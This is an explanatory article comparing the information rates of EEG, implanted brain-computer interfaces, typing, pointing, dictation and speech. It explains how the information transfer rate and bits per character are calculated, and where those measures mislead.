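# Bandwidth of EEG interfaces compared with typing, speech and implanted brain-computer interfaces

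## What bandwidth means for a brain interface

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records a person's brain activity and turns it, in real time or nearly so, into an action outside the body, such as typing a letter on a screen, moving a cursor or closing a robotic hand. Some BCIs use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Others use electrodes that a surgeon has placed on or in the brain. Engineers and journalists compare both kinds with typing and speech in bits per second. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely options someone chose. Published figures range from about one bit per second to hundreds of millions, and much of that spread comes from counting different things.

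### The parts of a brain-computer interface

*Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), divides a BCI into signal acquisition, signal processing and device output, with feedback to the user. A visual speller, a common type of EEG system, shows how these parts work together. The screen displays an array of letters, each flickering at its own rate. When the user attends to one letter, the visual areas at the back of the brain respond in time with its flicker, and the scalp electrodes record that rhythm. A program called the decoder finds the letter whose rate matches the recording. The letter then appears on the screen, where the user can check it.

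An implant for moving a cursor uses the same loop with different signals. The user tries to move a paralysed hand, electrodes in the motor cortex record the firing of nearby neurons, and the decoder converts the firing into a direction and speed for the cursor. The user watches the cursor and corrects the decoder's errors on the way to the target, so even a mediocre decoder can be usable.

Definitions of a BCI differ on whether the user must produce the signal deliberately. BNCI Horizon 2020, a European research roadmap, sets out an older definition under which users must choose to perform a mental task each time they want to send a message or command. Broader definitions also include "passive" systems, which need no deliberate act. The difference matters for bandwidth because a passive system, such as a headband that tracks drowsiness, may supply a steady stream of information about its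 wearer without the wearer sending any messages.

### Who uses one

Most clinical work with BCIs uses EEG, and its most common aim is recovery after a stroke. In *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China*, Chen, Qing and colleagues (2026) counted 134 Chinese trials registered by June 2026, 106 of which tested non-invasive systems. Typically, the patient imagines moving a weak hand, the EEG shows the accompanying change in brain rhythm, and a robotic glove or electrical stimulator moves the hand. The device has to detect one intention at the right moment, so it doesn't need a high bit rate.

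Implants have far fewer users. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that the risks of brain surgery restrict implant trials to people with severe disabilities. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review, could identify only 80 individual users across 112 studies. The number is now growing quickly. Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk founded in 2016, had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Its device remains investigational. In March 2026, China's regulator approved NEO, an implant whose electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, after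 a trial with 32 participants. NEO helps people with spinal cord injuries use a hand and is not meant for producing text.

The first Neuralink user, Noland Arbaugh, has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. Vance's *The Merge* describes how he used a computer before the operation by tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth. The implant was meant to let him browse the web, play chess and send messages by thinking about where the cursor should go. For someone in his position, the relevant comparison is with the mouth stick. Comparisons of implants with ordinary typing and speech set a few dozen people with paralysis against large numbers of healthy people who have practised since childhood.

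### Four ways of recording

EEG is cheap and portable and, according to *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode*, carries virtually no risk of injury. But eye and muscle movements add noise to the signal, users need help setting it up each day, and Jain and colleagues put its spatial resolution at only a few centimetres.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the brain's magnetic field from outside the head, so like EEG it needs no surgery. It locates activity somewhat better than EEG, but the fields are so weak that the user has to sit in a large shielded scanner. For now, that rules MEG out as an everyday interface, however accurate its decoding is.

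In electrocorticography (ECoG), a surgeon lays electrodes on the surface of the brain. Jain and colleagues estimate that each electrode picks up the combined activity of roughly 500,000 neurons, so it cannot isolate a single cell. An intracortical array is inserted into the brain tissue and can record individual neurons or small groups. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the older Utah array, a small block with up to 96 silicon needles, with Neuralink's N1 implant, which has 1,024 electrodes spread along 64 flexible threads.

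The best safety data on penetrating electrodes in people come from BrainGate, a long-running American trial of Utah-type arrays. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, report that its investigators logged 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, among 14 participants between 2004 and 2021. About half of the 68 involved irritated skin around the incision or the connector that passes through the scalp, and no device had to be removed because of an infection inside the skull. Fourteen people is a small sample for judging rare harms. ECoG avoids piercing the cortex, but Xing and colleagues caution that its long-term risks are different, not necessarily smaller.

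The table compares one system of each type. The EEG, MEG and intracortical figures come from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026). The ECoG figures are for W-HERBS, a design that had not yet been implanted when *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* (Simeral, Hosman and colleagues, 2021) described it. The last column is the number of channels multiplied by the sampling rate.

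| Method | Position of the sensors | Surgery | Channels | Samples per second, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | On the scalp | None | 128 | About 131,000 |
| MEG | Around the head, in a scanner | None | 208 | 208,000 |
| ECoG | On the brain's surface | Yes | Up to 128 | Up to 128,000 |
| Intracortical array | In the cortex | Yes | 256 | About 7.7 million |

The EEG cap and the ECoG implant produce almost the same amount of raw data. Yet ECoG has supported continuous speech reconstruction, while researchers still dispute whether EEG can produce open-vocabulary text. ECoG can do more because each sample is more closely related to the user's intention. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of invasive sensors at about 100 times that of scalp EEG.

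### Three quantities under one name

People use "bandwidth" for at least three quantities in discussions of brain interfaces.

Bandwidth can mean the raw data rate, the number of bits per second that the electronics record or transmit. The recorded rate depends on the number of electrodes, how often the device samples each one and how finely it measures the voltage. Neuralink gives the N1's raw rate as about 200 megabits per second, from 1,024 electrodes each sampled 20,000 times per second at 10 bits per sample. The implant's radio can send only about 1 megabit per second, so the rate it transmits is about 200 times lower than the rate it records.

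Bandwidth can also mean the amount of information a decoder can extract from the recording about a particular signal, such as the direction of an attempted movement, a sound the person is hearing or a word the person is reading silently. Claims about device capacity refer to bandwidth in this sense. They concern how much information about such a signal a device could carry, whether or not a person can use it to communicate.

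The last is the intended output rate, which is how fast a person can deliberately choose and convey messages or actions through the channel. Typing and speaking speeds measure intended output, so a brain interface can be compared with them only by this rate.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes a similar distinction as a funnel that narrows from interface capacity, to decodable neural information, to what the person has selected and confirmed as their own expression. Jiang adds that a system may predict a word or movement that the person then decides against. Counting that prediction as communication would credit the user with a message they chose not to send.

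Many decoders include a language model, a program that predicts likely text, which can turn poor signals into fluent sentences. Some of the information in those sentences then comes from the statistics of English rather than from the user, and a words-per-minute figure includes both. Khajehnejad and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt reports of open-vocabulary text decoded from EEG.

### From 92 megabits to less than two bits

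Simeral and colleagues measured both the raw data rate of the brain recordings and the user's output rate in one experiment. Two BrainGate participants with paralysed limbs, T5 and T10, each had two 96-electrode arrays in the brain. The usual cabled system sampled each of the 192 electrodes 30,000 times a second at 16 bits per sample, producing about 92 megabits per second.

Software reduced this stream to a few features for each electrode, chiefly how often nearby neurons fired and how much power the signal had in the frequency range of their spikes. One algorithm turned the features into horizontal and vertical cursor speeds, and another judged whether the person was trying to click, so megabits of voltage readings became three quantities. The participant used these to select a target in a grid of 36 squares. Picking one square out of 36 conveys about five bits, and in the wireless sessions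 T5 took roughly two and a half seconds per target. Accounting for errors, the median rate over the cable was 1.62 bits per second for T5 and 1.51 for T10.

The researchers then replaced the cables with radio transmitters that took fewer and coarser samples, 20,000 per second at 12 bits, which halved the raw rate to about 46 megabits per second. T5's median was now 1.81 bits per second and T10's stayed at 1.51, with no statistically significant difference between cable and radio. T10 set his personal best for the study in a two-minute block in which a transmitter lost almost 5 percent of its data. Across these conditions, the system recorded roughly 25 to 60 million raw bits for each bit of deliberate choice.

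Most of the recorded bits describe noise and neural activity unrelated to the cursor, but the decoder needs a rich recording to find the relevant part, so that ratio is not a measure of waste. Jiang likewise argues that reliably recovering a slow signal may take a far faster recording. Very sparse recording does seem to reduce typing speed. Simeral and colleagues cite an older implant with a wireless link of 11.7 kilobits per second, through which a person with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses, spelled set words at 1.15 correct characters per minute. T5, composing his own sentences on an on-screen keyboard, managed about 13. His link carried thousands of times more data and his text came about 12 times faster, but the two systems also differed in their electrodes and in how users selected letters, so the comparison is loose.

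Neuralink's 200 megabits per second is not directly comparable to a typist's few bits per second, because the first figure measures recorded data and the second measures the information a person communicates. A video camera filming the typist's hands would also produce megabits per second without making the typist write any faster.

### Why the comparison comes up in debates about AI

Some technologists argue that people will fall behind as artificial intelligence improves because human output is slow, and that the solution is a direct link to the brain. Jiang cites Neuralink's stated aim of raising human-machine bandwidth to achieve symbiosis with AI as an example of this view, and Vance reports that people in Silicon Valley call the end point "the Merge". Whether such a link would help depends on which of the three rates it raises.

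### Rough speeds in words per minute

Conversational speech runs at about 150 words per minute and everyday keyboard typing at about 40 to 50, with fast typists above 100. Implants that decode attempted speech have passed 60, and Khajehnejad and colleagues describe the best intracortical results as approaching natural speech under constrained conditions. Implants that decode attempted handwriting reach nearly 20. Picking letters with an implanted cursor is slower, at about 7 words per minute, based on the BrainGate results that Simeral and colleagues cite of a little over 37 correct characters per minute and counting five characters to the word. For EEG spellers, IEEE's *Brain-computer Interfaces* gives 5 to 10 words per minute. MEG has no settled figure for live conversation, since its results so far come mainly from identifying words or stretches of speech under experimental conditions.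 On these rough numbers, an EEG speller is about as fast as an implanted cursor, and both are much slower than implants that decode handwriting or speech.

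## How bits per second are calculated for spellers, cursors and text

Researchers usually measure a person's intended output on an EEG speller in selection bits, which are calculated as if every option on the screen were equally likely. For typing, they often use text bits, which depend on how unpredictable ordinary English is. A letter chosen from a 40-key screen is worth more than five selection bits but only about one text bit.

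A speller with 40 targets might take 0.8 seconds per selection, or 75 selections a minute, and pick the intended target 90 percent of the time. Its output would be 5.4 bits per second or about 1, depending on how the bits are counted.

### The information transfer rate

The standard score for brain-computer interfaces is the information transfer rate (ITR), which Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues proposed in 1998. It combines the number of targets, the accuracy and the speed into bits per minute or per second.

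The calculation starts from entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the next item in a sequence, given how predictable that item is. If all N targets are equally likely, the entropy is log₂N bits. A speller with 40 equally likely targets would therefore convey 5.32 bits per selection if it never made mistakes.

At 90 percent accuracy, someone who sees the speller select an E cannot be sure that the user wanted an E. The uncertainty about whether the selection is right is 0.47 bits. If it is wrong, the user might have wanted any of the 39 other targets, and identifying the right one would take log₂39, or 5.29 bits. This happens in one selection in ten, so it adds 0.53 bits on average, for a total uncertainty of 1.00 bit. An error-free selection from 40 targets would carry log₂40, or 5.32 bits, and subtracting the uncertainty leaves 4.32 bits per selection.

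This difference, the uncertainty before seeing the output minus the uncertainty after, is the mutual information between the user's intention and the speller's selection. Arslan and Sinha (2023), in *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs*, derive the usual formula from it, with P for accuracy:

bits per selection = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

Multiplying the bits per selection by 60/T, where T is the number of seconds per selection, gives bits per minute. The example speller's rate is 324 bits per minute, or 5.4 bits per second. A speller that picked targets at random would have a rate of zero.

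The choice of T strongly affects the score. Nagel and Spüler (2019), in *World's fastest brain-computer interface*, include the half-second pause between trials when they score their speller. If the example's 0.8 seconds included such a pause, leaving it out would raise the score to 865 bits per minute without the user writing any faster. The averaging method has a smaller effect. Arslan and Sinha note that researchers often calculate each person's ITR and then take the mean, which typically gives a higher figure than calculating ITR from the group's mean accuracy. Two users of the example speller with accuracies of 80 and 100 percent would have a mean ITR of 332 bits per minute, compared with 324 if it were calculated from their mean accuracy of 90 percent.

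### Criticisms of the formula

The formula is exact only if every target is equally likely and equally easy to detect, errors fall evenly on the other targets, and each selection is independent of the ones before it (Jiménez and Rodríguez, 2026, *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed–Accuracy Trade-off*). In English text, letters are neither equally likely nor independent, since E is far more common than Q, and U nearly always follows Q.

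Errors are also unevenly distributed. P300 spellers flash groups of letters, often the rows and columns of a grid, and look for a brain response about 300 milliseconds after a flash that includes the intended letter. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* (Speier, Arnold and Pouratian, 2013) cites an experiment with a row-and-column speller in which about 85 percent of errors landed next to the target or elsewhere in its row or column, so a wrong letter still helps identify the intended one.

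Arslan and Sinha examined the effect of uneven errors in spellers with flickering targets. Using EEG recordings from 105 people, they estimated how often the decoder mistook each of 40 targets for each of the others. An algorithm then searched for the mix of targets that would convey the most information given those errors. The maximum was higher than the standard ITR, mainly because the errors were uneven, so the standard formula understated how much information these spellers could convey. To reach the higher rate, however, users would have to select targets in the proportions the algorithm found, rather than choosing letters according to what they want to write.

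Calculated bit rates fall when they account for how predictable letters are in English. Speier and colleagues recalculated the rates from 11 published studies using the probability of each letter given the two before it. The rate for one speller with 72 targets fell from 23.0 to 9.3 bits per minute. Even the lower figure is too high, because seeing more than two preceding letters makes the next one easier to predict.

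The rescoring also changed which systems scored higher. In one of the 11 studies, word prediction raised users' output from 3.1 to 5.3 characters per minute but lowered the ITR from 19.3 to 17.9 bits per minute. Speier and colleagues concluded that the choice of score could have reversed or altered the findings of six of the 11 studies.

A user can raise the ITR by making mistakes and correcting them, because a correct press of the backspace counts as a correct selection. Speier and colleagues imagine users who each type the same ten characters in ten minutes, choosing from 40 targets. A user who makes no errors needs ten selections and scores 5.3 bits per minute. A user who makes five errors and fixes them needs 20 selections, 15 of them correct, and scores 6.4 bits per minute.

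Sometimes it is unclear what N should be. *Language Model Applications to Spelling with Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a speller in which five flickering targets move a cursor around a board of 32 characters and confirm the choice. N could be five, the number of brain responses the decoder tells apart, or 32, the number of characters the user can write.

Jiménez and Rodríguez studied a further problem, using P300 recordings from 63 people. A P300 speller can collect more data before each choice and so be slower but more accurate. When the researchers used ITR to decide when the speller should stop collecting, they found a systematic bias toward speed. The bias is easiest to see by comparing ITR with the number of correct characters. A user who deletes every wrong letter spends one correct selection on the backspace for each error, so the output in correct characters per minute is:

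(2P − 1) × 60/T

For the example speller, this comes to 60 correct characters per minute. If cutting the selection time to 0.5 seconds lowers accuracy to 70 percent, the ITR rises from 324 to 343 bits per minute, but the output falls to 48 correct characters per minute. At 0.8 seconds and 50 percent accuracy, the ITR would still be 126 bits per minute, but the user would make errors as fast as they could delete them and so make no progress on the text.

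Speier and colleagues point out that people can often read text with typos, so assuming that users correct every error may be too strict. This is an argument for ITR. How strict to be depends on how serious a mistake is, and a misspelled message is less serious than a wheelchair that turns the wrong way.

*Advancing ITR as a standard metric for real-time BCI performance assessment* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, criticizes ITR after finding that a BCI-controlled wheelchair had low ITR values but completed its task much faster than systems in earlier studies. Real-time controllers typically smooth their output over several readings and let the user correct course, so successive outputs are not independent choices. Li proposes a modified score that keeps log₂N and adds penalties for delay and low accuracy. The score predicted completion times in a simulated driving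 task, but only if Li had measured the user's accuracy just beforehand. It still needs testing by other groups and on other tasks. The mismatch between ITR and wheelchair performance is easier to accept, since a driver needs a few prompt commands and gains little from a large menu.

### Grid scores and Fitts's throughput

For implanted cursors, many researchers use a score called achieved bitrate. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, gave three BrainGate participants a task like the one Simeral and colleagues later used, selecting squares in a six-by-six grid. The squares lit up one at a time, at random, and after two minutes the researchers calculated:

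bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) / time

A negative result counts as zero. The formula subtracts incorrect selections to account for the backspaces a person writing text would need, and it uses N − 1 because one key is reserved for backspace. In two minutes the example speller would make 135 correct selections and 15 incorrect ones. The difference is 120, so it scores 5.29 bits per second, or 317 per minute. That is close to its ITR of 324 bits per minute, but the gap widens as accuracy drops, and at 50 percent accuracy the achieved bitrate is zero.

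The targets are random, so they are equally likely, word prediction cannot help, and the participant does not have to compose any text. Pandarinath and colleagues wanted to measure the interface independently of the phrase being typed and the keyboard layout.

Achieved bitrate also depends on the size of the grid. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, Neuralink applies the same formula to a game called Webgrid, whose public version has 30 rows and 30 columns. Each net correct selection counts as 9.8 bits, compared with 5.1 on a six-by-six grid. A bigger grid does not automatically give a better score, because smaller squares take longer to hit. However, someone writing on a 40-key keyboard does not need to be able to pick among 900 squares.

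Researchers who study mice and touchscreens usually report throughput, a measure based on experiments with hand movements that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954. Its common modern form gives each movement a difficulty in bits:

difficulty = log₂(D/W + 1)

The difficulty of a cursor movement, in bits, is log₂(D/W + 1), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Throughput is the difficulty divided by the time the movement takes. If a target is 100 pixels wide and 700 pixels away, the difficulty is log₂8, or 3 bits, and someone who reaches it in 0.75 seconds has a throughput of 4 bits per second. Researchers often replace the drawn width with one based on where the clicks landed. Scattered clicks then count as hits on a larger, easier target, which lowers the throughput of a person who rushes.

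Fitts's formula does not include the number of other targets on the screen. On a six-by-six grid, moving to the next square has a difficulty of 1 bit, and moving from one corner to the opposite corner about 3 bits. Achieved bitrate counts either move as 5.1 bits. The same cursor can therefore have two different scores in bits per second, and neither measures how much text its user could write.

### The information in a letter of English

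If writers used the 26 letters and the space equally often and in no particular order, each character would carry log₂27 bits, or about 4.75. Real text is much more predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon calculated that the figure falls to 4.03 bits after allowing for how common each character is, and to about 3.1 if the two preceding characters are also known.

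Frequency tables for longer sequences did not exist, so Shannon relied on people's knowledge of their own language. A volunteer saw part of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guessed the next letter until the guess was right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. When the volunteer knew about 100 letters of the preceding text, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

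The list of guess numbers, which are mostly ones, contains the same information as the original text. Shannon explained this by imagining the volunteer's identical twin, who would make the same guesses and so could recover every letter from the numbers. The entropy of the text therefore cannot exceed the entropy calculated from how often each guess number occurs, which gave an upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter. For the lower bound, Shannon calculated the smallest entropy that would let a perfect guesser produce the same frequencies, which was 0.6 bits per letter. He summarized the result as roughly one bit per letter.

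Later experiments with people gave estimates near the top of that range. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that in 1978 Cover and King had people gamble on the next letter of the same text, which gave an upper bound of 1.25 bits. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites a 2019 online experiment that put English at about 1.22 bits, and reports an almost identical result for Ukrainian.

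Language models can now do the guessing. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the token that came next a probability of one in eight, that token counts as three bits. Dividing the average number of bits per token over a long text by the average number of characters per token gives an estimate of the text's information content in bits per character. *LLMZip* (2023) sets out the mathematics and explains that the estimate is an upper bound because a model with imperfect predictions uses more bits than the text contains.

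*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to 925 Reddit stories and reports an average of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, or about one bit per character at three to four characters per token. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) also reports results within Shannon's bounds when the models had 100 characters of context. The estimate kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, and it was higher for poetry than for web pages or Wikipedia.

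One bit per character is an approximation for ordinary prose. The actual figure depends on the kind of text and how much of it the reader has already seen. The approximation does not apply to a random password, because each character is as unpredictable as a target in the grid task.

### What a decoder's language model supplies

Shannon also described a communication system in which the sender transmits only the number of guesses each letter took, and an identical predictor at the other end restores the text. A brain-computer interface with a language model relies on the same principle. Its decoder scores how well each possible letter fits the brain signal, then weights that score by how likely the letter is in context.

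Suppose someone has written a Q, and the next brain signal fits U and I equally well but rules out the other 38 targets. The language model selects U. The brain signal has supplied 4.3 of the 5.3 bits needed to select a target, and the statistics of English have supplied the last one. With a noisier signal, the model would have to supply more. In ordinary prose, a very good model could in principle supply all but about one bit per letter, as long as the brain signal was clear wherever the text was unexpected.

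A language model gives the user more words for the same effort. But when researchers apply the ITR formula to the corrected text, the score mixes the model's contribution with the user's, as a words-per-minute figure does. *Comparing P300 flashing paradigms in online typing with language models*, for instance, calculates ITR as if all 36 characters were equally likely, although a language model helped to choose them.

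A language model helps least with text to which it assigns a low probability, such as an unusual surname. It can also make errors harder to see, because a decoder that favours likely text will tend to make mistakes that look like correct English. Speier and colleagues observe that swapping one vowel for another often makes a different real word, whereas replacing a vowel with a consonant usually makes an obvious misspelling.

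In *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013) separate the part of the system that turns brain signals into selections from the part that turns selections into messages. They recommend measuring the first part with ITR or mutual information. The second part has a separate score, which includes the effect of word prediction.

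### Converting between selections and words

The example speller produces 60 correct characters per minute when its user fixes every error. That is 12 words per minute at five characters per word, and 60 bits of text per minute, or one per second, at one bit per character.

A fast typist at 120 words per minute produces 600 characters per minute, or ten per second. At one bit per character, that is ten text bits per second. If each character were instead counted as a choice among 40 equally likely keys, as a speller's selections are, the typist would score about 53 selection bits per second.

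| Way of counting | Example speller | Fast typist |
|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 12 | 120 |
| Correct characters per minute | 60 | 600 |
| Text bits per second | 1 | 10 |
| Selection bits per second | 5.4 | About 53 |

The typist is about ten times faster than the speller on every row. Comparing the speller's 5.4 selection bits with the typist's 10 text bits makes the speller appear more than half as fast, so an EEG figure in selection bits should never be compared with a typing figure in text bits.

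The conversion predicts real typing rates reasonably well. In sessions designed to measure peak performance, Pandarinath and colleagues recorded an average of 3.7 bits per second on the grid for T5, who also took part in the later wireless experiment. Dividing by log₂35 bits per selection gives about 43 net selections per minute. With the same implant, T5 typed 39 correct characters per minute, or about 8 words, when copying sentences on a keyboard laid out to shorten the cursor's path. That is 0.65 text bits per second, less than a fifth of his grid score.

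Copying is also easier than composing. Another participant, T6, copied text at 31.6 correct characters per minute but wrote 24.4 when she answered questions in her own words. The researchers attribute the difference to the mental work of composing, although they had also asked her to keep her hands as still as possible while answering, which the copying test did not require. Scores from cued spelling, in which the computer specifies what to select, may likewise overstate the speed of free spelling.

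The best measure depends on the question. ITR is useful for comparing two decoders that use the same targets and timing, if researchers calculate it before any language model changes the output. Nagel and Spüler defend it for this purpose but reject it as a measure of communication. In one of their experiments, the decoder recovered the flicker pattern a person was looking at, so the information came from the screen and the person had no message to send. Achieved bitrate works for comparing cursors on the same grid, and Fitts's throughput works for comparing a cursor with a mouse. For a wheelchair, the time taken and the number of dangerous errors are more informative than any bit rate.

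For writing, the most direct measure is correct words per minute in free spelling, reported with how much the language model contributed. An EEG speller and a keyboard both produce text, so they can be compared in words per minute without either kind of bit. Text bits become useful when the channels are less alike, for example when one person selects letters and another speaks whole words.

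## How fast people type, point and speak

### Keyboards and phones

The largest study of ordinary typing, *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), tested visitors to a typing-test website. Participants saw 15 English sentences of up to 70 characters, one at a time, and were asked to memorize each one and then type it as quickly and accurately as they could. The 168,960 people in the final sample averaged 51.56 words per minute, with a standard deviation of 20.2. The slowest tenth typed below about 26 words per minute and the fastest tenth above about 78. A few reached 120 or more.

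Most of these volunteers were young, 72 percent had taken a typing course, and more than half of the people who started the test did not finish it, so the general public may well be slower. The courses seem to matter little, since people who had taken one were only about 5 words per minute faster. Pressing the next key before releasing the last one matters much more. Most of the fast typists did this in 40 to 70 percent of keystrokes, and slow typists hardly ever did.

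Dhakal and colleagues timed each sentence from the first keypress to the last, which left out the time spent reading it and any rest before the next one. Someone typing at 120 words per minute finishes a 70-character sentence in seven seconds. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review of human information rates, take 120 words per minute as the speed of an advanced typist, convert it to 10 text bits per second and list that as a rate people keep up for minutes to hours. They took the speed from the study by Dhakal and colleagues, where it was the extreme and volunteers typed in short bursts. The average volunteer produced about 4.3 text bits per second. Professional typists in older typewriter studies, also cited by Dhakal and colleagues, managed around 60 to 75 words per minute, or 5 to 6 text bits per second.

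Zheng and Meister add that typists slow down drastically when typing random characters, so a fast typist could not keep up the 53 selection bits per second calculated earlier if the keys were chosen at random.

Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, repeated the test on phones with 37,370 volunteers, who averaged 36.17 words per minute with a standard deviation of 13.22. A subsample matched to the US population by age, gender and phone operating system averaged almost the same, at 35.99. The fastest volunteer reached 85, according to *Smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards* (2019), an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence. Everyday typing may be a little slower, as Palin and colleagues cite a study that logged 30 people's phones for three weeks and found an average of 32.1 words per minute.

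The phone typists who used only autocorrection averaged 43 words per minute, compared with 35 for those who used no software help and 33 for those who picked words from a list of suggestions. Slower typists may be more likely to use suggestions, but reading the list also takes attention away from the keys.

### Pointing

Fitts's experiments with arm movements gave some of the highest throughput figures. Zheng and Meister report that the well-practised volunteers, who moved a forearm rapidly between targets, reached 10 to 12 bits per second in bursts of about 20 seconds.

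Mouse users typically score about 4 to 5 bits per second in modern on-screen tests. Fitts's original figures were higher partly because he calculated difficulty as log₂(2D/W), which gives up to one bit more per movement than the modern formula. For a target seven widths away, the old formula gives 3.8 bits and the modern one gives 3.

Throughput doesn't convert directly into text. Suppose someone uses a mouse to pick letters from an on-screen keyboard, and the next key is typically three key-widths away. Each movement then has a difficulty of 2 bits. At 4 bits per second, they could pick two letters per second, which is 24 words per minute but only 2 text bits per second. Time spent looking for the next key would lower both figures.

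### Dictation

People speak much faster than they type, but a computer has to turn the sound into text, and someone has to fix its mistakes. Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues timed the whole process in *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2016). In a quiet room, 24 American university students each copied 50 short phrases by typing on an iPhone and another 50 by dictating to it. Dictation averaged 153 words per minute and typing 52, and the finished texts were almost equally accurate. Dictation was also about three times as fast for another 24 students who did the same task in Mandarin, averaging 123 words per minute compared with 43 for typing.

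The standard deviation of English dictation speed was 98 words per minute, compared with 17 for typing. Corrections probably caused much of that spread, because the speech recognizer's first transcript, before any editing, averaged 179 words per minute with a standard deviation of only 46.

The phrases averaged 28 characters, which takes about two seconds to say at 153 words per minute, so this too is a burst rate. But the students typed well above the phone average of 36 words per minute, so an ordinary phone user might gain even more from dictating. Much of the gain is recent and comes from better speech recognition. Ruan and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people who dictated set text to the software of the time managed 13.6 words per minute.

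### Eye trackers

Many people who can neither speak nor use their hands type with an eye tracker, a camera system that detects where on the screen they are looking. They typically rest their gaze on one key of an on-screen keyboard at a time. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*, put the usual speed below 10 words per minute. This is about as fast as an EEG speller or an implanted cursor, but eye tracking requires no electrode cap or surgery. An eye tracker is an especially close alternative to a visual speller because both depend on where the user looks.

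Gaze typing can be faster with Dasher, a program described in *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction* (2002). Letters drift across the screen in boxes, and the user steers into the box for the next letter. A language model makes the boxes for likely letters larger, so they are easier to hit, and a single eye movement can select several predictable letters. After an hour of practice, users wrote at up to 25 words per minute, compared with 15 on an on-screen keyboard. An expert who steered with a mouse reached 34 words per minute.

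SpeakFaster, a system built by Cai and colleagues, uses a language model to save keystrokes. The user types only the first letter of each word, so that "ishpitb" stands for "I saw him play in the bedroom". The model expands the letters into five candidate phrases based on the conversation so far. If none is right, the user can spell out part of a word or replace a wrong one. In simulations on short dialogue turns, the initials alone were enough about two-thirds of the time, and about half as often when the model was not given the earlier conversation.

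Two people with ALS who used SpeakFaster with their eye trackers wrote 29 to 60 percent faster than with ordinary word prediction. But 19 people who typed by hand on a phone gained little or no speed, despite making fewer keystrokes. Reading and choosing among suggestions takes time, so making fewer keystrokes speeds up writing only when each keystroke is slow. Selections on a brain-computer interface are usually slow too, so people using spellers have more to gain from prediction than people typing on a phone.

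The table converts these speeds at one text bit per character.

| Channel | Task | Words per minute | Text bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer keyboard, average | Copying sentences | 52 | 4.3 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Computer keyboard, fastest tenth | Copying sentences | Above 78 | Above 6.5 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Phone keyboard, average | Copying sentences | 36 | 3.0 | Palin and colleagues |
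| Phone dictation, average | Copying short phrases | 153 | 12.7 | Ruan and colleagues |
| Eye tracker, on-screen keyboard | Typical use | Usually below 10 | Below 0.8 | Cai and colleagues |
| Eye tracker, Dasher | After an hour's practice | Up to 25 | Up to 2.1 | *Fast Hands-free Writing by Gaze Direction* |

### Why speech has two bit rates

For speech, Zheng and Meister start from 160 words per minute, the recommended pace for narrating a presentation. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is 13 bits per second. The most widely quoted figure for speech is 39 bits per second, from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019).

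Coupé and colleagues recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages, from nine language families, reading translations of 15 short texts aloud at their normal pace after some practice. They cut every pause longer than 150 milliseconds from each recording, then divided the number of syllables in the text's dictionary pronunciation by the remaining duration. The average was 6.63 syllables per second, with a standard deviation of 1.15. The slowest reader averaged about 4.3 and the fastest 9.1.

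The information per syllable came from separate collections of written text. For each language, the researchers calculated how uncertain the next syllable is to someone who knows only the syllable before it:

bits per syllable = −Σ p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y)/p(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability of syllable x, p(x, y) is the probability of x followed by y, and the sum runs over all such pairs. When y is the first syllable of a word, x is a marker for "start of word", so the calculation ignores earlier words.

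Information per syllable ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 bits in Vietnamese. Multiplying this by syllables per second gave an average of 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10.

The languages cluster around 39 bits per second because those with less information per syllable are generally spoken faster. A language with 5 bits per syllable needs 7.8 syllables per second to reach that rate, while one with 8 bits needs only 4.9. This trade-off removed only part of the variation, since the spread relative to the average was 17.3 percent for syllable rate and still 13.0 percent for information rate. Coupé and colleagues suggest that a dense language spoken quickly would be hard to plan and to follow, and that a sparse one spoken slowly would make people hold longer stretches in memory. Their recordings of people reading aloud can't test that explanation directly.

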